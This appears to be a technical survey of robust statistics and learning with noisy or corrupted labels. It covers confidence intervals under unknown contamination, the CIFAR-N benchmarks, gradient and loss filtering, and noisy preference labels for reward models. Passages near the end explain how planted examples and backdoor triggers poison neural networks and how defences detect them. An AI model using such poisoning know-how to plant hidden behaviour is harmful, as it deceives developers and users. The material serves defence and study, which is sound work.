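up to logarithmic factors, where V is a version of the VC dimension for several classes. The upper bound assumes that the candidate rules include the best classifier for the noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues write ε for the share m, but it is not the corrupted fraction. With 40% uniform flips between two classes, m is zero for any κ below 0.2.

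The irreducible term comes from inputs whose noisy labels may carry no information about the true class. In the proof, one input has probability m and always gets the same noisy label, though its true class could be any of the K. No method can do better on that input than a random guess, which is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. Outside such inputs, a decision that adds some amount to the clean error adds at least κ times that amount to the noisy error, so a rule that does nearly as well as possible on the noisy labels must also do well on the clean ones.

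The two irreducible terms are close when there are many classes. For m = 4%, they are 3.6% and 4% with ten classes, but 2% and 4% with two. A learner could remove the difference by guessing at random on the low-signal inputs, but only if it could identify them.

Im and Grigas had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier with a coarser measure. They let ρ be an upper limit on ρ₁ + ρ₀ at every input. The excess error of ERM is then at most 3ρ plus a term that vanishes with more data, and no method can guarantee less than ρ/16. Both bounds are proportional to ρ, so ERM is optimal up to a constant factor, but at ρ = 0.2 they are 60% and 1.25%, too far apart to show much about its actual accuracy. If every label is flipped with probability 20%, ρ is 0.4 and the upper bound is a useless 120%, whereas the theory of Zhu and colleagues gives an irreducible error of zero.

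Their lower bound shows why anchor points are not enough. It uses three inputs. One is certainly a complaint and another is certainly "other". With ρ = 0.2, the third has a clean probability of either 0.556 or 0.444, and flipping 10% of the labels for its more likely class makes the noisy probability exactly one half in both cases. The anchor points reveal the flip rates for their own inputs but not for the third. The value 0.556 is also the threshold 1/(2(1 − ε)) for ε = 0.1.

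### What near-optimality does not prove

Zhu and colleagues' result concerns the worst case over all problems with a given m and κ, including those in which the labels on low-signal inputs are unrelated to the truth. A firm that knows the structure of its errors can exclude most of those problems, so the result does not imply that correcting for label noise is pointless.

In the class-conditional example, ignoring the noise gives the wrong answer for every email with p(x) between 0.5 and 0.8. If these make up 10% of all emails and their average p(x) is 0.65, the excess error is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. Loss correction with the right matrix removes this excess error, given enough data. Im and Grigas accordingly limit their claim that correction is unnecessary to cases "without any additional assumptions".

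Zhu and colleagues also work out when ignoring the noise is safe. If every clean label is certain, ignoring the noise is safe as long as the true class is still the most common label at each input. Class-conditional flip rates of 40% and 10% satisfy this, so at those rates correction matters only for ambiguous inputs. If the clean labels can have any degree of ambiguity, ignoring the noise is safe only when, at each input, every class has the same flip rate, all wrong labels are equally likely, and the correct label is more likely than any wrong one.

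With ten classes, uniform errors can therefore affect almost 90% of the labels before the best decision changes. Zhu and colleagues tested this on the MNIST handwritten digits. A small neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% with clean labels to 95.3% with 75% of labels wrong, 84.9% with 85% wrong, and 9.1% with 90% wrong.

### Human label errors on CIFAR-N

Uniform errors are easy to simulate, but people don't make mistakes at random. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cat and truck. The images already had reliable labels, so the researchers could count the errors. Three workers labelled each image, and a single worker was wrong about 18% of the time. Labels chosen by majority vote, called the "aggregate" set, were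 wrong 9.0% of the time.

A third set, "worst", uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers made a mistake, which makes 40.2% of its labels wrong. Choosing those labels requires knowing the true ones, so "worst" is a stress test that an ordinary project would not produce. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one worker labeled each image, and 40.2% of the labels were also wrong. The two collections are called CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, or CIFAR-N together.

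Wei and colleagues found that the errors were not class-conditional. They divided the images of each true class into five groups by appearance, and the error patterns differed between groups far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶). Some errors are also debatable. When a picture shows a man holding a flatfish, the official label is usually "flatfish", but workers tend to choose "man".

The table combines percentage accuracies from Wei and colleagues and from Zhu and colleagues. DivideMix and ProMix are elaborate methods designed to identify correctly labelled examples during training.

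| Method | Aggregate (9% wrong) | Worst (40% wrong) | CIFAR-100N (40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network, noise ignored | 87.8 | 77.7 | 55.5 |
| Full network, loss correction | 88.2 | 79.8 | 57.0 |
| DivideMix | 95.0 | 92.6 | 71.1 |
| ProMix | 97.7 | 96.3 | 73.8 |
| Linear classifier on ResNet-50 features, noise ignored | 91.8 | 87.8 | 58.0 |
| Linear classifier on DINOv2 features, noise ignored | 98.7 | 95.7 | 83.2 |
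| Linear classifier on DINOv2 features, sigmoid loss | 98.9 | 96.7 | 82.0 |

Loss correction gained only about two points on the human "worst" labels. Wei and colleagues also trained on artificial errors with the same average noise matrix, but made class-conditional, as the correction assumes. Standard training then reached 86.7%, nine points higher than on the "worst" labels, and loss correction reached 86.9%. A likely reason for this small gain is that most pictures have a clear true class, so the correction had few ambiguous inputs to help with. Most of the damage probably came from the network memorising individual wrong labels, which a noise matrix does not prevent.

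Zhu and colleagues avoided memorisation by not training most of the network on the noisy labels. They used DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, to turn each picture into a list of numbers. They then fitted an ordinary logistic regression to those numbers and the noisy labels, as if every label were correct. In 2024 this method beat the published CIFAR-N leaderboard on every label set except "worst".

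Much of the gain comes from DINOv2, which the competing methods did not use. With features from a ResNet-50 trained on unlabelled CIFAR images, ignoring the noise did worse than DivideMix on all three datasets in the table. Some noise-robust losses also did slightly better than ordinary logistic regression on the same DINOv2 features, though not on CIFAR-100N. Good features can therefore matter more than elaborate noise handling, but noise handling can still help.

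With clean labels, the same linear classifier reaches 99.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 92.9% on CIFAR-100, so the wrong labels lower accuracy by 3.5 points on "worst" and 9.7 on CIFAR-100N. Although 40% of the "worst" labels are wrong, Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most likely label is wrong for at most 4% of images. This is consistent with the 3.5-point loss, although both figures come from the same features.

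### Results from 2025 and 2026

The advice to ignore the noise does not extend to training the whole network. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with a smaller DINOv2 model, adjusting all the weights raised accuracy with clean labels from 96.1% to 98.2% but lowered it with the "worst" labels from 91.1% to 67.4%. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop for another pretrained network, from 98.4% with clean labels to 72.1% with the "worst" labels. Retraining without the 30% of examples that their method flagged as mislabelled raised the latter figure to 89.1%, while removing as many examples at random gave 73.0%.

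*Beyond Small-Loss* (Li and Wang, 2026) poses a more serious challenge, because Li and Wang kept the DINOv2 features fixed, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. They classified skin images into eight diagnoses, the most common of which had 54 times as many images as the rarest, and added artificial label errors. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average accuracy across the eight diagnoses. A linear classifier that ignored the noise scored 62.2% with clean labels, 40.9% with 40% uniform errors, and 48.1% with 40% errors between similar diagnoses. The best noise-robust methods scored 55.6% with the uniform errors and 56.7% with the errors between similar diagnoses.

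These results are consistent with the theory. Menon and colleagues show that the guarantee for equal flip rates does not extend to balanced accuracy, which uses a cutoff other than one half when classes differ in size. The skin images were also much harder to classify than CIFAR even with clean labels, so more of them may have been close to a decision boundary. Still, the results show that good general-purpose features are not enough when rare classes matter.

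No robust method was best for both kinds of label error. Co-Teaching, a popular method, trains two networks that select low-loss examples for each other. When the label errors were between similar diagnoses, it never recognised three of the rare diagnoses, a failure that its overall accuracy of 68% did not reveal.

In *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025), classifiers trained on a network's intermediate features reached 83.2% on images from a new source when training made no allowance for noise, and 85.2% when it treated suspect examples as unlabelled. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) reports that several methods with strong results on artificial label errors did worse on Animal-10N, a data set with real labelling mistakes, possibly because their designers had tuned them to artificial errors. Results on artificial errors are therefore weak evidence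 for choosing a method to handle human ones.

### Checking which assumption fits

The most informative check is to relabel a random subset. The firm could draw 500 emails and have careful readers label them without seeing the original labels. If 50 of the original labels turn out to be wrong, the overall error rate is probably between 7.5% and 13%. This number alone doesn't distinguish the rows of the table on where errors fall, so the firm should also make these comparisons:

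1. **Between classes.** If workers mislabelled 40% of complaints and 10% of other emails, ignoring the noise will give wrong answers for some ambiguous emails.
2. **Within a class.** The firm can split the true complaints by length, language, date and worker. Error counts of 18 in 50 short complaints and 22 in 50 long ones are compatible with a single rate, and loss correction is reasonable. Counts of 5 and 35 are not.
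3. **Against one half.** For any suspicious kind of email, 20 relabelled examples are a useful start. If at least half of the labels of that kind were wrong, there would be only about a 2% chance of finding five or fewer errors.
4. **Between careful readers.** If two readers often disagree, many emails have p(x) near one half, where even a modest error rate can change the best decision.

A random subset can miss rare kinds of email. A kind that makes up 4% of the total will contribute about 20 of the 500 emails, but one that makes up 0.4% will contribute about two, so the firm should sample the rarest kinds separately.

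Software that looks for wrong labels is cheaper but tends to miss concentrated errors. Li and colleagues' method compares how each example would change the trained network under its given label and under the closest alternative. After two passes through the CIFAR-10 data, its estimate of the error rate was within 1.5 points of the truth. After 40 passes, by which time the network had memorised the wrong labels, it estimated 28.9% on the "worst" CIFAR-10 labels instead of 39.4%, and 19.2% on CIFAR-100N instead of 41.3%. It found 54% of the CIFAR-100N errors between dissimilar classes but only 28% of those between similar ones. A high estimate is good evidence of many errors, but a low one doesn't rule out a group of inputs with mostly wrong labels.

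If the label error rates differ between classes but not within them, the firm can use loss correction. If the rates are well below one half everywhere and few emails are ambiguous, it can train a simple classifier on pretrained features without correcting for the noise. If most labels for some kind of email are wrong, the firm should relabel that kind, because training on the existing labels would make the classifier give the wrong answer. For a kind that makes up 4% of the file, this means reading 400 emails.

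When two approaches seem reasonable, the firm can compare them on relabelled emails that it did not use for training or for estimating the rates. If two classifiers disagree on 25 of 500 such emails, one would have to be right on at least 18 of those 25 for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

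## Stating uncertainty when the corrupted fraction is unknown

An analyst can calculate a median without knowing ε, but a valid margin of error depends on ε. With 10,000 observations from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the median's 95% margin is about ±0.025 if the data are clean. If 5% may be corrupt, the margin is about ±0.088, because it must also allow for a shift of up to 0.066.

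Some robust estimators need ε as an input, but Lepski's method often makes it possible to use them without knowing ε. The analyst calculates an estimate for each of several guesses at ε, then keeps the smallest guess whose estimate agrees with the estimates for all the larger ones. Luo and Gao (2024) note in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* that this works for estimation in most settings. But the chosen guess can be lower than the true ε, so a margin of error based on it may be too narrow.

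### Why the data cannot reveal ε

Cho, Luo and Gao (2025) give the simplest example in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*. Suppose 10% of the firm's 10,000 labels are "complaint". The data could be clean, with 10% of genuine emails being complaints, or no genuine email could be a complaint and a corrupt source could have supplied 10% of the file, all marked "complaint". Both explanations give the same distribution of labels, so an interval that is valid in both cases must contain 0% and 10%, however many labels the firm collects.

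A distribution that fits the model with one value of ε also fits it with every larger value, because Q may consist partly of draws from P. The data can therefore give a lower bound on ε, as when 5% of supposedly normal values are at 100, but not an upper bound. The upper bound, ε_max, has to come from outside these data. With ε_max = 0.05, the firm can conclude that between 5.3% and 10.5% of genuine emails are complaints, ignoring sampling error.

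An interval that is valid at ε_max is also valid at every smaller ε. The remaining question is how short such an interval can be when the true ε is below ε_max.

### The price for a normal mean

Luo and Gao answer this for a normal mean with known standard deviation 1 and ε_max = 0.05. The shortest valid interval has a length of order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)),

compared with 1/√n + ε when the analyst knows ε. For 10,000 clean observations, the orders are 0.33 and 0.01, with constants dropped. Halving the second takes four times as much data. Halving the first requires raising n to the fourth power, from 10,000 to 10¹⁶.

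These orders describe how slowly the interval shrinks, and 0.33 is not its actual length. The formula treats ε_max as a constant and drops it. A second formula in the same paper keeps it:

1/√n + ε_max/√(log(nε_max² + e)) + ε_max/√(log(ε_max/ε + e)).

For 10,000 clean observations, this gives 0.037. It also shows that when ε_max is no larger than about 1/√n, the loss from not knowing ε is at most a constant factor.

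### How contamination hides a shift

Suppose 10,000 clean observations come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An ordinary confidence interval would rule out a mean of 0.05, which is five standard errors away. But could the true mean be 0.05, with 5% contamination accounting for the difference?

The shifted normal curve, multiplied by 0.95, lies below the original at every value up to 1.05, and contamination can fill nearly all of that gap. Above 1.05 the shifted curve is higher, and contamination cannot remove the excess. At least 15.05% of the observations in a contaminated sample from the shifted curve would therefore exceed 1.05, against 14.66% in a clean sample from the original. In a sample of 10,000, the difference is about 39 observations, but the count varies by about 35 by chance, so the data cannot reliably distinguish the two cases.

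A larger sample would reveal this shift, but a smaller shift could still go undetected. For a shift of 0.025, the curves cross at 2.06, where observations are rare. Detecting that shift with 600,000 observations is about as hard as detecting a shift of 0.05 with 10,000. For a shift of 0.0125, the curves cross at 4.1, and the equivalent sample is about 6 billion. If the data do contain outliers, they can hide the mismatch in the tail at any sample size, which is why the formulas have a term in ε that more data does not reduce.

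### An interval that adapts

Luo and Gao's interval works because contamination cannot remove clean values. If the mean were large, many observations would have to fall in the upper tail, so a thin upper tail is evidence against a large mean.

1. Choose a tail point t, such as 2. A standard normal value exceeds it with probability 2.28%.
2. Find the value u that twice this share of the observations, 4.55%, exceed.
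3. Set the upper limit for the mean at u − t + 2/t, which is u − 1 here. If the mean were any higher, at least 15.9% of the clean values would exceed u, and so at least 15.1% of all the observations, apart from sampling error. Only 4.55% do.
4. Get a lower limit from the lower tail in the same way.
5. Repeat for every t from 1.6 up to a maximum that grows with n, and keep the tightest limits.

None of these steps uses the true ε. Outliers in the upper tail raise u, which loosens the upper limit but cannot make it wrong. Tail points far from the centre give tight limits when there are few outliers, but when there are many, they dominate the far tail and the interval relies on points closer to the centre.

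The term 2/t is much larger than the argument needs, as the gap between 15.1% and 4.55% suggests. Using it keeps the proof simple but makes the interval long. An analyst can instead use exact normal probabilities and allow √(log(2/0.05)/(2n)) for sampling error in the observed shares. The table gives approximate 95% margins on clean data with ε_max = 0.05.

| Observations | Analyst knows the data are clean | Median, always allowing for 5% | Adaptive, exact probabilities | Adaptive, Luo and Gao's formula |
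|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±0.020 | ±0.088 | ±0.084 | ±0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.002 | ±0.068 | ±0.037 | ±0.45 |
| 100,000,000 | ±0.0002 | ±0.066 | ±0.024 | ±0.37 |

With 10,000 observations, a margin of error that adapts to the unknown corrupted fraction is barely smaller than the median's margin with a fixed allowance for 5% corruption. With a million observations, adapting cuts the margin nearly in half, but the reduced margin is still about 19 times what the analyst could report if the data were known to be clean. The published formula establishes the rate at which the margin shrinks, but its constants make it a poor choice in practice.

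### When the interval cannot shrink at all

Even this slow improvement depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution. The Laplace distribution has heavier tails, and 5% contamination can give a Laplace sample centred at 0.051 exactly the same distribution as a clean one centred at 0. Unlimited clean data therefore cannot bring the margin below ±0.051. Always allowing for 5% gives ±0.054, so adapting gains almost nothing. Adapting fails in the same way for t-distributions. For a uniform distribution of known width, by contrast, the interval's length is of order 1/n + ε, because the centre can be located from the sharp edges.

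The analyst also has to know the standard deviation exactly. A clean normal sample with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is indistinguishable from a sample with 5% contamination whose clean part is normal with mean 0.04 and standard deviation 0.99. Luo and Gao prove that estimating the standard deviation from the data does not solve this, even though robust estimates are accurate. Since analysts rarely know a standard deviation to within 1%, this may be the most serious practical limit on their result.

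Total-variation contamination, which can remove good data, also rules out shrinking intervals. A sample that looks like clean normal data with mean 0 could have started as normal data with mean 0.125, with 5% of it altered.

### Many dimensions

For a mean with d coordinates, the confidence interval becomes a region that contains the true mean with high probability. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the region's smallest possible diameter is of order 1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)) when the clean data are normal with known covariance. A million clean observations in 100 dimensions give a diameter of order 0.33, the same as 10,000 in one dimension.

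Their optimal region applies the one-dimensional limits in every direction, which takes time exponential in d. They also prove a statistical query lower bound, like those for estimation. To get a region with diameter of order 1/√m, a statistical query algorithm needs either exponentially many averages or a precision that corresponds to d raised to a power proportional to m. Robust estimation has no such barrier under Huber contamination, so here not knowing ε increases computing time and reduces accuracy.

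Diakonikolas and colleagues nearly match this bound with an algorithm that starts from a feasible robust estimate. The algorithm reweights the observations to find the smallest share of the data it must discard for the averages of low-degree polynomials to match those of a normal distribution centred at the estimate. If this share is small, the estimate must be close to the true mean. The algorithm can do this search with standard linear programming.

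The algorithm is a long way from practical use. Its region has radius 11/√k, where k is the highest degree it matches, and the argument already assumes the starting estimate is within 1 of the truth. The radius falls below 1 only when k is at least 122, and for k = 122 the theorem requires more than d⁴⁸⁰ observations.

### Regression without the price

In one important case, not knowing ε does not increase the order of the confidence interval's length. Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, study linear regression with oblivious noise, such as the spurious amounts from the utility's faulty radio link. Their interval for a single coefficient has a length of order 1/(√n(1 − ε)), and no method could improve on this order even if ε were known.

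For one input variable distributed symmetrically around zero, the method tests each candidate slope. If a candidate is correct, subtracting its predictions leaves only noise, which is unrelated to the input whatever the noise distribution. The analyst multiplies the sign of each remaining error by the corresponding input and sums the products. For the correct slope, this sum varies around zero by an amount the analyst can calculate from the inputs alone, without knowing ε. The interval contains every slope whose sum is close enough to zero.

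If the slope is wrong, the errors vary with the input. Gross outliers have errors that keep the same sign whichever slope the analyst tries, so they don't help reveal a wrong slope, and the interval widens as they become more common. The interval remains valid because constructing it doesn't require knowing how many outliers there are.

With several inputs, Xie and colleagues first remove the part of the chosen input that the others predict. They then use the Huber loss to subtract the other inputs' effect on the outcome, and replace the sign with a smooth version. Their proof requires the number of observations to be well above the square of the number of inputs. In simulations with 20 inputs, 200 or 1,000 observations and up to 80% corrupted outcomes, the intervals covered the true coefficient at least 95% of the time. A bootstrap based on the Huber loss gave intervals of comparable length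 but tended to fall short of 95% coverage and took 25 to 180 times as long.

On Boston housing data with 11 explanatory variables, least squares found eight significant at the 5% level, and the robust method found six. After about 10% of the prices were deliberately corrupted, the robust method still found four: crime, the pupil–teacher ratio, access to highways and the number of rooms.

The result fails when the errors depend on the inputs. Xie and colleagues show that clean data with a slope of zero can be identical to data with a slope of 0.07 in which 40% of the outcomes are corrupt. The result therefore does not apply to the link that replaces readings with zero.

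### Wrong objects, sound measurements

Bradley Efron's *two-groups model* allows less freedom than Huber's but more than a fully specified model. An unknown fraction of the objects are contaminants, whose true values can be anything, but the instrument measures every object with the same normally distributed error. In a sequencing experiment, for example, some cells of another type may slip into the sample, but the laboratory still sequences each cell properly.

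Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, find that if the analyst knows the measurement error's variance but not the corrupted fraction ε, the shortest valid interval has a length of order n^(−1/4) + √ε, up to a logarithmic factor in the second term. If the variance is also unknown, the length is at least of order n^(−1/8). The improvement over Huber's model arises because the measurement error blurs the outliers too, so they cannot fill the gap between two curves as precisely.

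The method tests candidate means. For each one, it removes the known blur, subtracts a clean component that makes up half of the data (the smallest share the model allows), and checks whether the remainder could be a probability distribution. It uses Fourier transforms, which turn the blur into multiplication.

An analyst has to assume the two-groups model before calculating the interval. Wang and colleagues prove that no procedure valid for all Huber contamination can produce the shorter interval whenever the data fit the two-groups model. They consider the assumption reasonable for people who take the measurements themselves, but not for those who only receive the finished dataset.

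### Proportions near zero

Not knowing ε is less of a problem when the true proportion is close to 0 or 1 than in the example with 10% complaints. If none of the 10,000 labels is "complaint", contamination cannot be hiding many genuine complaints, because it can't remove them. Cho and colleagues show that in this case the interval from 0 to 4 log(2/α)/n, where α is the accepted chance of missing the true value, is valid for any ε below one half. At 95% confidence, that is 0 to 0.15%. For yes-or-no data in general, the interval's length is of order min(p, 1 − p) + 1/n + ε, where p is the true proportion.

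More information per observation also helps. If each observation is a count of successes in many trials, such as the number of complaints among a customer's 100 emails, its distribution is nearly normal, and a scaled version of Luo and Gao's rate applies. But Cho and colleagues prove that in a random network where all of some members' connections may be corrupt, the interval for the connection probability cannot get shorter as ε falls.

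The table compares these settings for 10,000 clean observations when ε is unknown. It leaves out constants, so the last column is the safer comparison.

| Setting | Order of the shortest length | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Regression slope, oblivious noise | 0.01 | 4 times as much |
| Two-groups model, known variance | 0.10 | 16 times as much |
| Two-groups model, unknown variance | 0.32 | 256 times as much |
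| Normal mean, Huber contamination, known variance | 0.33 | n⁴ |
| Normal mean, Huber contamination, unknown variance | 1 | No amount is enough |
| Proportion of 10%, yes-or-no data | 0.1 | No amount is enough |

### Prediction intervals

Sometimes the analyst wants a range for the next outcome instead of for a parameter. *Split conformal prediction* provides one for any regression model. The analyst fits the model on one part of the data and measures the sizes of its errors on the rest, called the calibration set. The margin around each new prediction is the value that 90% of these errors stay below. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration set, the interval covers the outcome at least 90% of the time.

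Zhang and colleagues separate the effects of corruption in the two parts. Corrupted calibration data change the margin. If the model's errors on clean data are standard normal, the correct 90% margin is 1.645. With 5% corruption in the calibration set, the margin can settle anywhere between 1.62 and 1.94, however large the set is. At 9% corruption it can reach 2.54, and at 10% it has no upper limit, because the corrupted errors alone can fill the top tenth. The corrupted fraction therefore has to stay below the accepted miss rate to keep the margin bounded.

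Corruption affects an interval's coverage less than its length. At 5% corruption, an interval that aims for 90% coverage still covers at least 89.5% of clean cases. Zhang and colleagues credit Barber and others with a correction that multiplies the accepted miss rate by 1 − ε. Using ε_max in place of ε is safe, and on clean calibration data, allowing for 10% corruption lengthens the interval by only about 3%.

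Corrupted training data change the predictions themselves. The effect on the margin is at most proportional to the corrupted fraction if the training method limits how far replacing part of the data can move the predictions. Quantile regression with a penalty on large weights does this when the inputs are bounded, and doubling the penalty halves the bound. Least squares does not, since one extreme outcome can move its predictions arbitrarily far. If the calibration set is clean, the coverage guarantee still holds, and corrupted training data only make the intervals less useful. An organisation that can check only a few hundred records should therefore check the calibration set first.

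### Ways to set ε

The most direct way to obtain a ceiling on ε is to audit a random sample of records against their source. If 12 of 500 are corrupt, the 97.5% upper limit for ε is just over 4%. Using this limit as ε_max in a 97.5% interval gives at least 95% confidence overall. For the median of normal data, the allowance for contamination is then about 0.054 standard deviations.

An audit that finds no corruption in 370 records puts a ceiling of 1% on ε. For 10,000 observations, this equals 1/√n, the level at which not knowing ε makes only a constant-factor difference. For a million observations, that level is 0.1%, and establishing it as a ceiling takes about 3,700 clean records. The ceiling covers only corruption that the auditors can recognise. If they can't tell a competitor's fake complaint from a real one, they will count it as clean.

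Without an audit, the analyst can report results for several values of ε. For the median of 10,000 normal observations, the 95% margin is ±0.025 at ε = 0, ±0.034 at 1%, ±0.088 at 5% and ±0.16 at 10%. If the estimated treatment effect is 0.12, the interval excludes zero at 5% but not at 10%. The analyst can also report the ε at which the conclusion changes, here about 7%, so that readers who know how the data were collected can judge whether that much corruption is plausible.

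A structural assumption can shorten the interval more than either of these, but it needs supporting evidence from outside the data set. The utility could show that the radio link corrupts readings before any equipment processes them, and test the link with known signals on cold and warm days. A laboratory could measure reference samples repeatedly to establish its instrument's error. Such checks can show that an assumption is false, but they can't prove it true. If the evidence is weak, the analyst should report the wider interval for Huber contamination alongside the shorter one.

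## Applying the model to neural networks and language models

Most of the guarantees so far depend on knowing something about the clean distribution, such as its shape or a limit on its variance. Nobody can write down the distribution of genuine emails, photographs or web pages, so it is unclear which results still apply to neural networks trained on them.

The limits on accuracy carry over to neural networks and language models. If two clean distributions are within ε/(1 − ε) of each other in total variation, contamination can make them look identical, whatever their shape. The guarantee for empirical risk minimisation also holds for any distribution of inputs, but it requires far more examples than the VC dimension. A large network can often fit every label in its training file, including the wrong ones, and may then make many errors on new emails. Filters and confidence intervals carry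 over worst, because they depend on how much clean data naturally vary.

Researchers have therefore applied robust methods to two quantities that every network produces during training, the gradient and the loss of each example.

### Filtering by gradients

An example's gradient is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters. It describes how the example's loss changes as the parameters change, and so how training on that example alone would move them. Training ends roughly where the average gradient is zero. Corrupted examples affect the result by shifting this average, so limiting their effect is a problem of estimating a mean. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, built an algorithm on this idea, using the kind of filter that protects a mean:

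1. Train the model in the usual way on all the remaining examples.
2. Calculate each example's gradient at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction, and remove examples with the highest scores.
5. Repeat until the variance is below a threshold.

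Suppose 5% of the examples are corrupt and their average gradient along some direction is 19. Since the average over all examples is zero, the clean examples must average −1, so the model is not at the best point for clean data. But the gap between the two groups also adds 0.95 × 1² + 0.05 × 19² = 19 to the variance along that direction, which is easy to detect if clean gradients have a variance of about 1.

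The guarantee assumes that the variance of the clean gradients is at most σ² in every direction, for all parameter values. The algorithm then ends at a point where the average clean gradient is at most of order σ√ε, even under strong contamination. Such a point is close to the best one if the loss is convex, because every local minimum is then global, but for a neural network it may be a poor solution where the gradient happens to be small. The proof also requires more examples than parameters. With a million parameters, σ = 1 and ε = 0.05, that means at least 20 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

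In the original experiments, a linear spam classifier had an error of 3% on clean data. When 1% of the emails were planted, its worst error was 7.3% with SEVER and between 13.4% and 20.5% with the alternatives. When 3% were planted, the error with SEVER reached 13.5% because the filter missed some of them. The model classified these emails correctly at first, so their gradients were zero, and the filter could detect them only after it had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the worst error on these attacks to 7.4%. The other experiments used either the same kind of linear classifier on simulated data or ridge regression, which predicts numerical outcomes, so none of the experiments tested a neural network.

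### Discarding examples with high loss

*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) describes a simpler method that needs only the loss on each example. *Iterative trimmed loss minimisation* trains a model on the whole dataset, keeps a fixed share of the examples, say the 95% with the lowest loss, and updates the model on those. It then chooses again from the whole dataset, so an example dropped in one round can return in the next.

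Removing high-loss examples works when corrupted examples fit the model badly. But a competent attacker can plant examples that shift the model during training so that it fits them well. In a simulation by Diakonikolas and colleagues, removing high-loss examples still left an error above 30% when 1.5% of the data was planted, compared with 5.8% on clean data.

DORO, a method from Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, combines trimming with the opposite idea. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) concentrates training on the examples with the highest loss, so that the model also learns to handle small groups that it would otherwise neglect. Bad examples tend to have high losses too, so DRO concentrates on them as well. Zhai and colleagues assume Huber's model and trim before concentrating. With a batch of 1,000 examples, ε = 1% and a focus on the hardest tenth, one step of DORO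 works as follows:

1. Calculate all 1,000 losses and set aside the 10 highest.
2. Average the next 99, which are the highest tenth of the remaining 990.
3. Adjust the network to reduce this average, then draw a new batch.

The researchers tested DORO on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, using a network that predicts whether a person has blond hair. Accuracy in the worst of 16 groups was 53.9% with ordinary training, 66.4% with DRO and 72.2% with DORO. With another version of the method, the gain over DRO was smaller, from 67.8% to 68.3%. In every case the researchers used group labels to choose the best version of the network, and they found no satisfactory way to choose it without those labels.

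The theory provides little information about groups this small. Its upper bound on the worst group's average loss is the larger of three times DORO's own loss and (3σ/α)√(ε/(1 − ε)), where σ limits the root mean square loss and α is the smallest group's share of the data. For CelebA, α is about 0.8%, so with ε = 0.5% the second term is about 27σ. But σ alone already limits the average loss of a group that size to σ/√α, or about 11σ.

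Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that combinations like DORO can be counterproductive because the kind of DRO in them is sensitive to extreme points. The paper instead treats corruption of the training data and later changes in the inputs as separate problems, and gives an efficient algorithm with error of order √ε. The method covers only convex losses applied to a weighted sum of the inputs, which again excludes neural networks.

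### When correct examples look like errors

If a network has learned mostly from English emails, genuine Spanish complaints will have a high loss. They make up 4% of the firm's emails, so a firm that discards the 5% of examples with the highest loss could discard all of them. The defence would then remove good data, which Huber's model assumes the corruption cannot do.

On CelebA, DORO's worst-group accuracy was highest when it set aside 0.5% of the examples and fell when it set aside more. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so setting aside 1% would have been enough to exclude the whole group. Zhai and colleagues suggest that 0.5% may be the true rate of bad examples, but losing rare good examples could produce the same peak.

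In another experiment, the researchers removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training records from a data set on reoffending because a network fitted them badly. DRO then became stable. But the ordinary network was right about only 69% of people, so many of the removed records may have accurately described people who behaved unexpectedly.

Other detectors have similar trouble with rare classes. *RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned examples, reports that for one simple attack, a detector called SCALE-UP wrongly flagged 19% of clean examples when all classes were the same size. In two tests with unequal classes, it flagged more than half.

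Deliberate poison often has a low loss, so trimming high-loss examples can also leave the poison in the data. A *backdoor* is behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) finds that networks usually learn backdoor examples more easily than clean ones, and that most of the examples with the lowest loss are poisoned. Its defence therefore strengthens the backdoor in one network, uses that network's low losses to find the poisoned examples, and trains a second network without them.

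High loss is a reason to inspect an example but only a weak reason to delete it. A firm that trims high-loss examples should read a random sample of what it has removed. If most of the sample is genuine, or if one language or class dominates it, the trimming is probably doing harm.

### Wrong preference labels

Companies that train language models often pay people to say which of two answers is better. They use these labels to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The labels can be wrong for all the same reasons as email labels, and also because the two answers are often close in quality.

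*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well people notice a wrong label. Fifty participants chose between pairs of answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and in 91% of these cases they did not object. Asking annotators to justify their labels is therefore a poor check, though the result does not mean that 91% of labels are wrong.

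Wu then swapped labels at random and trained reward models on the result. The *reward margin* is the average difference between the score of the better answer and that of the worse one. The margin of a model with 86 million parameters halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and that of a model with 2 billion halved at 32.6%. Accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, fell much less. It dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, and the smaller model stayed above 61% until 30% were wrong.

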